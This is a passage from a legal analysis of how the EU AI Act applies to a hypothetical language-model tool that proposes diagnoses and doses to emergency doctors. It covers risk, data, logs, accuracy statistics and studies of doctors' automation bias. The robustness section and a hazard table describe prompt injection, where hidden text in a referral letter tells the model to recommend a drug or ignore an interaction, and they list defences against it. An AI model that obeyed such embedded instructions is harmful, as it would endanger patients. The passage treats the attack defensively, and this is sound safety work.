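The high-risk requirements apply to the finished system, which also makes them easier to meet. The software company can measure how often Example A proposes a wrong dose without knowing how the model works inside. Prof. Valmed already has a certificate under device law, though its assessment did not yet include the AI Act's requirements.

One objection is that a software company with twenty employees can't dictate terms to a model supplier with millions of customers. The supplier would earn little from one medical device and take on a great deal of potential liability. If the company buys access through a cloud platform, it may not have a contract with the model's developer. CERRE (2025) describes such platforms as influential intermediaries that "the Act barely contemplates". The platform is probably a supplier under Article 25(4),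 but it may know little more about the model than its customer does.

More fundamentally, a supplier cannot promise information it does not have. No supplier can list in advance every situation in which its model will misread a medication record, and a model trained on much of the public internet does not come with a reliable account of which patients its training text describes. Damages for a broken promise would not help much either, because the authorities still treat the software company as the provider, whatever its contract says about who pays.

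Contracts can probably solve the problems of permission, stable versions and access for testing, at least for companies that suppliers consider worth negotiating with. The software company must still do its own clinical testing to find failures that nobody has documented. A company that cannot get an acceptable agreement could run an open model on its own computers, if the licence allows medical use. It would then control the version and could let an assessor examine the model directly, but it would have to do more of the testing and maintenance itself.

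## Meeting the requirements on risk, data, records and accuracy

Five articles of the AI Act impose most of the technical work on the maker of Example A, the software that proposes diagnoses and doses to emergency doctors. Medical device law already requires much of that work.

| Article | What device law already requires | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A continuous process for finding hazards, controlling them and judging the remaining risk | Risks to fundamental rights, test thresholds fixed in advance, and explicit attention to children and other vulnerable groups |
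| 10, data | Clinical evidence that suits the device's purpose | Rules on the origin, preparation, representativeness and bias of training, validation and testing data |
| 11, technical documentation | A file on design, risks and testing | Details of how the maker developed the AI, and reasons for its choice of accuracy metrics |
| 12, logs | Traceability of devices and production records | Automatic records of events while the software runs |
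| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Proof that the device performs as intended, and protection against unauthorised access | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and measures against attacks specific to AI |

Several of these additions are harder to meet for a maker who bought its language model from another company.

### Managing the risks

The European Commission's *Article 9* describes a risk-management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then evaluates those risks, including under foreseeable misuse, along with any that emerge after sale, and adopts measures against them. The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The maker of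 Example A therefore doesn't have to solve a hospital's staff shortage, but it must consider that a rushed doctor may accept a proposal after only glancing at it.

Device makers already do most of this under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) applies the standard to software that inspects implants in a factory. The manufacturer must document how the inspection could fail, verify that each control works, and monitor the remaining risk during production and after sale. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on combining the Act's requirements with existing processes like this one.

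The main change from ISO 14971, which concerns injury and damage, is that the Act also covers harm to fundamental rights. If Example A proposed weaker pain relief for one ethnic group, the maker would have to treat this as a hazard even if it caused no lasting injury. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, would not prove that the maker had done so. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that this standard governs an organisation's processes, not a particular product.

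For Example A, the list of hazards would include at least these:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The model assumes a normal kidney value and proposes too high a dose | Take the value only from the laboratory system |
| Omissions | The model overlooks an allergy mentioned in an old letter | Search for allergies separately and show them beside every proposal |
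| Sensitivity to wording | "Chest tightness" and "chest pain" lead to different proposals for the same patient | Test reworded versions of each case and standardise the input |
| Outdated guidelines | The search retrieves a dosing table that the hospital has withdrawn | Give every document an owner and an expiry date |
| Malicious text in a record | A hidden sentence in an uploaded letter tells the model to ignore a drug interaction | Remove hidden text and check every proposal with separate software |

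Suppose the maker tests for the first hazard with 2,000 cases involving drugs cleared by the kidneys. In 30 of them, the model bases its proposed dose on a kidney value it made up. Article 9 puts design changes first, so the maker stops using the model to calculate doses. The model still suggests the drug, but ordinary code reads the latest laboratory value and applies a dosing table. If that value is missing or more than 24 hours old, the system shows no dose.

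On 2,000 new cases, two wrong doses remain, both for patients whose kidney function fell sharply after their last blood test. The maker adds the test result and its time to the screen, and warns in the instructions about patients whose kidneys are failing quickly. The new control also creates a hazard, because a patient who needs the drug at once may not have had a blood test. The maker could show the standard first dose where the guideline gives one. It must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for this hazard and for the software as a whole.

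The two laws set slightly different tests for that judgement. The Act requires the provider to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design, while the MDR requires reduction as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A filter that blocked half of all doses would be feasible and would prevent some errors, but it would make the software nearly useless. Article 9 allows "an appropriate balance" between measures, so a maker can probably reject such a filter under both laws if it records its reasons.

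### Which data Article 10 covers

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant to the intended purpose, sufficiently representative, and as complete and error-free as possible. The provider must document where the data came from, how it prepared them, what it assumed, and which biases and gaps it found. The data must also suit the place where the system will be used. For example, American records usually give creatinine, the common measure of kidney function, in different units from those used in many European hospitals, and confusing the two makes the value wrong by a factor of about 88.

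What counts as training, validation or testing data depends on what the maker does with them. The definitions in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the law as adopted, lead to this division for Example A:

| Data | Category | Does Article 10 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's pre-training text | Training data, at least for the model | Disputed |
| Case records for fine-tuning | Training data | Yes |
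| Cases for refining the standing instructions and settings | Probably validation data | Yes, if the system counts as using training |
| Cases for the final test | Testing data | Yes |
| Retrieved guidelines and the patient's own record | Input data | No |

Testing data must provide an independent evaluation. A maker who rewrites the software's standing instructions after seeing the test results has used those test cases for tuning and needs new ones for the final test. Guidelines that the software retrieves are not used to train it, so Article 10 doesn't cover an outdated dosing table, but Articles 9 and 15 do.

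The dispute in the first row is over which systems "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data" (Article 10(1)). The broad reading includes Example A because a trained model writes its advice, regardless of who trained it. Otherwise, a company could avoid much of Article 10 by buying a model instead of training one, although skewed data would harm patients just as much. Article 10(6) applies the data rules only to testing data when a system is developed without training techniques. On the broad reading, Article 10(6) is meant for rule-based software such as a conventional dosing calculator.

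On the narrow reading, which starts from the maker's own work, a company that only writes instructions for a finished model has not trained anything, so Article 10(6) covers it. The Act defines training data as data for training an AI *system*, whereas the supplier trained a *model* before this system existed. The data criteria also depend on the system's intended purpose, and a large part of the public internet cannot sensibly be judged complete for emergency medicine. Legislators put general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which requires a summary of the training content but does not require that content to be representative. Annex IV, on technical documentation, also provides for makers that use pre-trained tools from others and requires them to describe how they integrated or modified those tools.

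The broad reading fits the wording of Article 10(1) better, but hardly any maker could comply with it using what suppliers now disclose. Legislators replaced that paragraph in the 2026 amendment but changed only its cross-references, leaving the question unsettled.

Article 10(3) may offer a compromise, because it allows a combination of data sets to meet the criteria together. The maker could argue that its fine-tuning records make up for what the pre-training text lacks. However, it can't say much about the combination if it knows little about the pre-training text, which is the larger part. Good test results are evidence about the system rather than the data. The safest course is to apply Article 10 fully to all the data the maker chooses, ask the supplier about the rest, and record what remains unknown. Article 10 already requires providers to identify data gaps and explain how they can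 address them.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

To find out whether Example A serves some ethnic groups worse than others, the maker may need to know patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids the processing of such data with limited exceptions. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026 in place of Article 10(5), allows providers of high-risk systems to process it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

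- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
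- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

The amendment extended this permission to hospitals and other deployers, and to providers of other systems and models, but does not require them to test for bias. Article 4a was not postponed, so makers can prepare their bias tests before the high-risk duties start.

The fourth condition is a problem for Example A, which sends every case to a model on another company's computers. Data protection law distinguishes a contractor that processes data on a company's behalf from an outside party, but Article 4a refers only to "other parties". A cautious maker would remove the ethnicity label before sending each case to the model, then compare the results by group on its own computers. Even this may not satisfy the condition, because the supplier would still receive health data, which are also sensitive.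 Running the model on the maker's own computers would avoid the problem.

Some bias tests don't need real patients' ethnicity. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in two experiments. In the first, they instructed each model to write 1,000 fictional patient cases, 100 for each of ten diseases, and to follow American disease statistics. The patients' races differed significantly from those statistics for every model and every disease.

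The second experiment is closer to what Example A does. Xing and Gouliev took ten real emergency cases and varied only the patient's race (Black, White, Hispanic or Asian). Each model listed ten possible diagnoses ten times for every version, for a total of 2,000 lists. The researchers noted where the experts' top three diagnoses ranked in each list, counting a missing one as eleventh, and tested whether the ranks differed by race. They found no significant differences for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four for Llama 3.3 and eight for Grok 3.

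Ten cases and four races allow dozens of comparisons, so two significant differences could be due to chance, though eight are harder to explain that way. Ten runs per version are also too few to detect a modest difference, so a model with no significant differences may still be biased. All five models are now old, and the racial categories and statistics are American.

The method is more useful to a maker than the ranking. Changing one word in a case is easy, and if that is enough to find the bias, Article 4a does not permit the maker to use real patients' ethnicity. But the method can't reveal every bias. If doctors write shorter notes about patients who speak the local language poorly, the software may serve those patients worse even if the notes never mention their origin, and the maker would need real records to discover this.

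### Documentation and logs

Under Article 11, the technical documentation must allow an authority or a notified body to judge whether the system complies. A medical device maker adds the information the Act requires to its existing technical file instead of keeping a separate one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the documentation must, among other things, list and justify the accuracy metrics and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps must do the same testing as larger companies, but may save some writing by using a simplified Commission form, which notified bodies must accept.

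The logging requirement is a larger change for device makers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the maker of Example A has to decide what traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" means.

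A sensible aim is that an investigator can establish, months later, why the software proposed a particular dose. For that, the log would need to contain:

- the time, the patient's case and the user;
- the complete text that the software sent to the model, with the versions of the standing instructions and of every retrieved document;
- the exact version of the model and its settings, including the one that controls randomness;
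- the model's original answer and any later checks or changes;
- the proposal that appeared on the screen, and whether the doctor accepted, changed or ignored it;
- errors, interruptions and cases in which the software withheld a dose.

The log must store the model's answer, because running the same text again may produce a different one, and the supplier may have retired the model. It must also store the patient data the model used, not just a link to the patient's record, because a nurse may have since corrected the record. These logs will hold a lot of health data, so the maker must also restrict who can read them.

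The doctor's response is the log entry that makers are most likely to leave out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This probably overstates what the law requires, since Article 12 doesn't mention such interactions. Recording them is still good advice, because a maker should know if, for example, doctors reject 40% of the proposed doses for one drug. The AAI Institute also recommends recording users' changes.

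### Accuracy without a threshold

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that accuracy here means how well the system performs its task, not the statistical measure called accuracy. They expect a harmonised standard on accuracy, still in draft in January 2026, to prescribe procedures and leave the difficult judgements to providers. They identify four such judgements, using the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer.

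The first is which metric to use. An app may advertise 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that software which never detected it could score about as well. The same can happen with Example A. If 5 of 1,000 patients with headaches have bleeding in the brain, software that never proposes bleeding is right about it 99.5% of the time, but its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is zero. Raising recall usually lowers precision, the share of warnings that are correct, so the maker has to decide how many unnecessary scans to accept for each bleed found.

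Next, the maker has to decide how to balance several metrics. A combined score is convenient, but strong results on diagnosis can hide poor results on dosing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately, so that readers can see which errors the maker tolerated.

The third judgement is how to measure. The test cases should resemble the patients the software will be used for, including combinations such as elderly women with kidney disease, who may be missing even if the set has enough women and enough elderly patients. The last judgement is where to set the threshold, which a maker could base on an average doctor, the best doctor, or a doctor using today's reference works. One suggestion is that software that replaces a specialist's check should perform better than the specialist, while software that adds a check might be useful at a lower level. Example A leaves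 the decision to the doctor, which supports a lower threshold only if doctors catch its mistakes.

Article 9 limits this freedom by requiring the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, so it can't wait for the results before deciding what is appropriate.

### What a test of 1,000 cases can prove

Suppose a panel of emergency doctors reviews 1,000 test cases and finds 12 recommendations that could have injured the patient. The observed rate is 1.2%, but another 1,000 cases would probably give a somewhat different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

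(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.012), n is the number of cases (1,000), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.7% to 2.1%. If the maker had decided in advance that the whole interval must lie below 2%, the software would fail, even though the observed rate is 1.2%. With 24 harmful recommendations in 2,000 cases, the rate would be the same, but the upper limit would fall to about 1.8% and the software would pass. The maker should also fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the software more likely to pass by chance.

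A test that finds no harmful recommendations in 1,000 cases also leaves some doubt. If the true rate of harmful recommendations is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 0.3%. The test can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, a hospital that received 50,000 recommendations a year could still get about 150 harmful ones.

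Device manufacturers already use this calculation to plan tests. Zanon Diaz and colleagues give it as n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability), where n is the number of cases the product must pass without a failure. At 95% confidence and 99% reliability, their typical values for high-risk inspections, n is 299. At 95% confidence and 99.9% reliability, it is 2,995.

Three complications make the evidence weaker than the headline number suggests:

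- **Small groups.** If only 50 of the 1,000 patients are children and none receives a harmful recommendation, the true rate for children could still be as high as 5.8%.
- **Repeated runs.** Running 100 cases ten times each reveals how much the answers vary, but it is not equivalent to testing 1,000 patients. If the results for the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs contain about as much information as 182 separate cases.
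- **Rare dangers.** A random sample may contain hardly any patients with a given deadly condition. Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend that 25–50% of the items in an inspection test be defective, with artificial defects if there are too few real ones. A medical maker can similarly add dangerous cases, but must then weight the results to estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

The last problem is worse for Example B, the control-room software, because a gas network may go years without a serious fault. The software's maker will have to rely heavily on simulated alarms and show that they resemble real ones.

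### Why exam scores are not enough

A high score on a medical exam, which a model supplier may offer as evidence of accuracy, can help the maker choose a model, but the exam does not test the maker's document search or dosing code. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that machine-learning research mostly evaluates models to compare them with each other, whereas the Act's accuracy requirement concerns a particular application in its setting. Exam questions also come with the relevant facts already selected, while Example A has to find them in a long and untidy record. A multiple-choice exam would not detect the invented and missing sentences that Asgari and colleagues counted in clinical notes.

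A system's score can also rise because the test answers were in its training data or document collection. Xing and Gouliev connected DeepSeek V3 to web search and to a knowledge base of real cases with the experts' diagnoses, and instructed it to give the knowledge base 90% of the weight. The mean difference between racial groups fell by 0.0949 from 0.2588 for the model alone, though not every measure improved. If the knowledge base included the ten test cases, the system could look up the expected answers, and the improvement would be weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients. A maker using retrieval should keep its test cases out of the document collection and preferably test on recent hospital records that the supplier cannot have used in training.

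### Robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. To test this in Example A, the maker could rewrite each of 200 cases in five ways, with abbreviations, spelling mistakes and a different order of facts, and report how often the proposal changes in a way that matters clinically. The maker also needs a plan for when the supplier's service fails, since showing no proposal is safer than showing an old one.

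The Act is no clearer about how much resilience is enough than about how much accuracy is. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which earlier scholars had largely neglected. One difficulty is that the first paragraph requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while the fourth requires as much resilience as possible. A maker that stops at the appropriate level should be ready to explain why it did not go further.

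The MDR's cybersecurity rules already require protection against unauthorised access. The Act adds, where appropriate, measures against attacks on the AI itself, including corrupting the training data or a pre-trained component, feeding the model inputs that make it fail, and extracting confidential information. The maker of Example A can protect its own fine-tuning records, but it is unlikely to find a weakness planted in the supplier's model. For that it depends on the supplier's security, which Article 55 regulates only for models with systemic risk.

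The maker itself is responsible for guarding against malicious text in a record, usually called prompt injection. Because the model receives its instructions and the patient's documents as one text, it can't reliably distinguish them. Someone could therefore hide an instruction to recommend a certain drug in a referral letter, for example in white text on a white page. The Act doesn't name this attack, but it fits the description of inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The maker can strip hidden text, label documents as reference material rather than instructions, and prevent the model from changing the record. It should also put hidden instructions in test letters and count how often the model follows them. None of these measures stops every attack, so separate software should still check each dose against safe limits.

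Under the amendment, a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in that law. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so this rule doesn't apply to Example A. It probably applies to Example B when a gas network uses it as a high-risk system, but the maker would still have to prove separately that its advice is accurate and robust.

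## Designing human oversight and instructing users

Some of the software's proposals in Example A will be wrong however well the maker tests it, and the Act relies on the doctor to catch these errors. Articles 13 and 14 require the maker to design and explain the software so that a doctor can catch them. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign suitable people to oversee the software. Recent experiments suggest that doctors who use such tools do better on average but often miss the tools' mistakes.

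### What the instructions must disclose

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For Example A, they would have to cover at least:

- the maker's identity and contact details, and the software's intended purpose;
- the accuracy a hospital can expect, the metrics behind that figure, and circumstances that may lower it, such as notes in another language;
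- known risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as accepting doses unread on a busy shift;
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients, and the input data the software needs;
- features that help a doctor interpret or explain a proposal;
- the human oversight measures;
- any changes that the maker planned and had assessed in advance;
- the necessary hardware, the expected lifetime, and maintenance, including updates;
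- how to collect, store and read the logs.

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is of little use to a hospital. A useful entry would report the 12 harmful recommendations in 1,000 test cases, name the drugs involved, and state that only 50 of the patients were children.

The maker should be careful how it describes the reasons a language model writes beside a proposal. Those reasons are also generated text and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the dose. The laboratory value and the guideline passage are more useful because the doctor can check them.

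The Act addresses these instructions to the deployer, in this case the hospital. MDCG (2025) distinguishes the deployer from the "user" in device law, who is the professional or lay person using the device. An emergency doctor may never open instructions sent to the purchasing department, so the maker should also put the most important warnings on the screen.

### What the overseer must be able to do

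The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The maker can build oversight measures into the software, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the risk and enable the overseer to do five things. The table shows one way to divide the work for Example A.

| The overseer must be able to | The maker builds in | The hospital carries out |
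|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Warnings about missing data or a failed document search | Training on known weak points before a doctor gets access |
| Remain aware of over-reliance | No preselected dose, and no single button that accepts everything | Regular review of how often doctors accept wrong proposals |
| Interpret the output correctly | The laboratory value, its time and the guideline passage beside each dose | A pharmacist whom doctors can ask |
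| Disregard or override the output | Rejecting a proposal takes no more effort than accepting it | A written rule that doctors need no permission to reject one |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A switch that removes the proposals and leaves the patient record working | Practice in working without the software |

Software that only gives advice is easy to stop, but the maker has to decide what the screen shows afterwards. In Example B, the operator would need the plain alarm list at once, because an empty screen during a fault would be dangerous. Intervening can also cause harm. MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical device should not let a person interrupt a critical step if that would leave the patient at risk.

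The MDCG accepts human oversight as a risk control, but safe design still comes first. If the manufacturer can prevent the model from inventing kidney values, it must do so rather than rely on warning doctors to check for them.

Article 14 is vaguest about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce. The point about context is persuasive, since a provider does not control how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. The Act is stronger on design than the paper suggests. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and device law already requires manufacturers to reduce user errors. Accepting a wrong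 dose from the system is such an error, and a manufacturer can measure how often it happens.

*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification and that guidance on compliance will follow. Until then, makers can consult a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

### What the hospital has to do

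The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's main duties, which start on 2 August 2028 for Example A. The Commission has the power to limit duties that device law already covers, but the European Parliament and Council excluded Article 26 from that power.

Before it starts using the software, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The treating doctor is the obvious person to check each proposal. Someone else, perhaps a senior emergency physician, should look for patterns across patients. Authority means that a junior doctor can reject a proposal without asking anyone, and support should include enough time to check it.

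The hospital can organise its staff as it likes, but it must use the software according to the instructions, so it should read them before signing the contract. For example, if the instructions require a pharmacist to confirm certain doses, the hospital will need a pharmacist on the night shift.

As an employer, the hospital must also inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses the system. Staff will probably ask about the logs, which may record every proposal a doctor accepted or rejected. A manager could use these logs to judge the doctor instead of the software.

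Once the software is running, the hospital has three continuing duties:

- It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. For Example A, this means keeping medication lists current and removing withdrawn guidelines from the document collection.
- It must monitor the software as the instructions describe and pass relevant findings to the maker. If it has reason to think that the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the maker or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. (Serious incidents have their own reporting rules.)
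- It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and for longer if the software's purpose calls for it. Six months seems short for dosing errors, which may come to light only when a patient complains.

Another paragraph may confuse a public hospital, because it forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that is not in the EU database. The Act's registration duty applies to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so Example A would not normally be in the database. The sensible reading is that the ban covers only systems subject to that duty.

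The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to AI of every risk level, including tools that hospitals build for themselves. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, taking into account people's training and the setting. They need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. Legislators considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and especially burdensome for smaller companies.

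For Example A, the weaker wording will make little difference after August 2028, because Article 26 separately requires competent and trained overseers. The hospital could satisfy both articles with a session in which doctors work through realistic cases, including some with wrong proposals.

### What a patient can ask for

Three further duties protect the people a system helps make decisions about, but they apply only to systems listed in Annex III. Example A is high-risk because it is a certified device, so none applies to it.

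| Duty | Emergency-call triage assistant | Example A | Example B in a critical gas network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that the system is helping to decide about them (Article 26(11)) | Yes | No | No, because it makes no decisions about individuals |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Yes, if the deployer is a public body or provides a public service | No | No, the article leaves out critical infrastructure |
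| Explain a decision on request (Article 86) | Yes, if it significantly affects the person | No | No, for the same reason |

The assessment in the European Commission's *Article 27* describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect and how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong, including how to complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Private hospitals may also have to do the assessment, since the European Commission's *Recital 96* names healthcare among the public services that private entities provide. Under the 2026 amendment, the deployer can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

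Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An emergency caller whom the triage assistant wrongly graded as non-urgent could use this right. It would not be available to a patient who received the wrong dose after a doctor accepted Example A's proposal, and Article 26(11) would not require the hospital to tell her that software had proposed the dose.

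The patient would have to rely on other law. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, says Article 86 is overshadowed by the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, and here a doctor decided. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the patient might argue that a doctor who accepts every proposal has left the decision to the software. This argument is untested for medical advice. It would be more practical for the patient to ask the doctor for reasons under national medical law and to request her own data, including any in the logs.

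This division is hard to defend from the patient's side, because a wrong dose can harm her as much as a wrong place in the queue. The best defence is that a notified body has examined the device and that doctors already have duties to inform their patients, though those duties don't necessarily include mentioning software. Hospitals can choose to tell patients about the software anyway. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states may also be able to require more scrutiny from public bodies.

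If Example A also ranked waiting patients, it would fall under both Annex I and Annex III. MDCG says that Annex I should then prevail, but its answer is about conformity assessment. The three duties depend on whether Annex III lists the system, so they would probably still apply to the ranking.

### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources, as Example A might. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions. They answered each question first without the assistant, then saw its answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong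 ones.

The citations had a large effect in both directions:

| Situation | Doctor thought a source supported the assistant | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, assistant right: doctor adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Doctor right at first, assistant wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The lower row covers only 48 decisions, and the 95% interval for the 34.8% is about 17% to 53%. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to convincing or unconvincing citations, so those who found a source convincing may already have been less sure of themselves. Even so, the doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, which is a bad result for a feature that makers add for safety.

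A randomised simulation came closer to a real consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers randomly assigned each case to live suggestions from a language-model assistant or to no assistance. Doctors could submit three diagnoses, and after statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. Assisted consultations took about 11% longer.

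When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis first, as did 38.8% of those who never saw it, because difficult cases mislead both people and models. Counting every shared mistake as automation bias would therefore greatly exaggerate the bias. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 0.89 to 5.19), and the study was too small to rule out a serious effect. The unassisted doctors also had no reference works, which biases the comparison in the assistant's favor, and one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

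Studies of AI that reads images vary even more. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

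By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which readers harmfully adopted wrong AI advice in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). The rate is low largely because the model was wrong in just 120 of those readings. Among those 120, the rate was 10%, still far better than in the mammogram study.

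Doctors' own accounts do not reliably show how much AI influences their decisions. In interviews with German general practice trainees for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most said that the physician makes the decision, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. However, three acknowledged a case where an AI output had nearly swayed them.

### Whether a human in the loop makes the software safe

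The case for keeping a doctor in charge and giving them a good tool is fairly strong. Besides the two studies above, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). Pooled studies also favour assisted clinicians on several measures, but their risk of bias is substantial. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier randomised trial, found no significant improvement from access to GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

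An improvement on average doesn't make the doctor a reliable safeguard against a particular wrong proposal. The figures from Chanda and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when assistance stops helping. Let d be the doctors' accuracy alone and q the tool's accuracy, and assume that their mistakes are independent. The doctors adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where the advice was wrong:

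gain = (1 − d) × q × 0.643

loss = d × (1 − q) × 0.354

If doctors working alone are right 70.8% of the time, the tool helps once it is more than about 57% accurate. If they are right 95% of the time, as they may be with routine doses, the tool has to be more than about 91% accurate to help. At these rates of reliance, a tool that is right 85% of the time would help with hard questions but make routine prescribing worse.

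Suppose again that a hospital receives 150 harmful recommendations a year. If doctors reject 65% of them, about 53 get through. If the wrong advice comes with a convincing source and doctors reject only 35%, about 98 get through. The doctors in the experiment had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so a rushed emergency doctor who sees the advice first would probably catch fewer.

Oversight can also fail when doctors reject correct advice. *AI Consilium* notes that in several trials, doctors working with a model did not reliably outperform the model alone, and the doctors in the dermatology study rejected about a third of the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes. These findings do not justify removing the doctor from an emergency department, where much of the evidence comes from examining the patient and never appears in a written case. But the maker should count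 oversight as a safeguard in its risk file only to the extent that it has measured how well the oversight works. It could do this by randomly assigning doctors to receive either sound advice or advice with planted errors, as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* set out to do.

### Which designs help

Showing sources is worthwhile only if they support the answer. In the dermatology study, the assistant correctly answered 92.9% of the questions for which most of the doctors rating them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the others. The maker of Example A should therefore check automatically that the cited passage contains the proposed drug and dose, and withhold the citation if it doesn't. Highlighting the relevant sentence should also help, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer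 to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A language model's fluent written explanation may well be more persuasive than a visual one, whether or not the recommendation is right.

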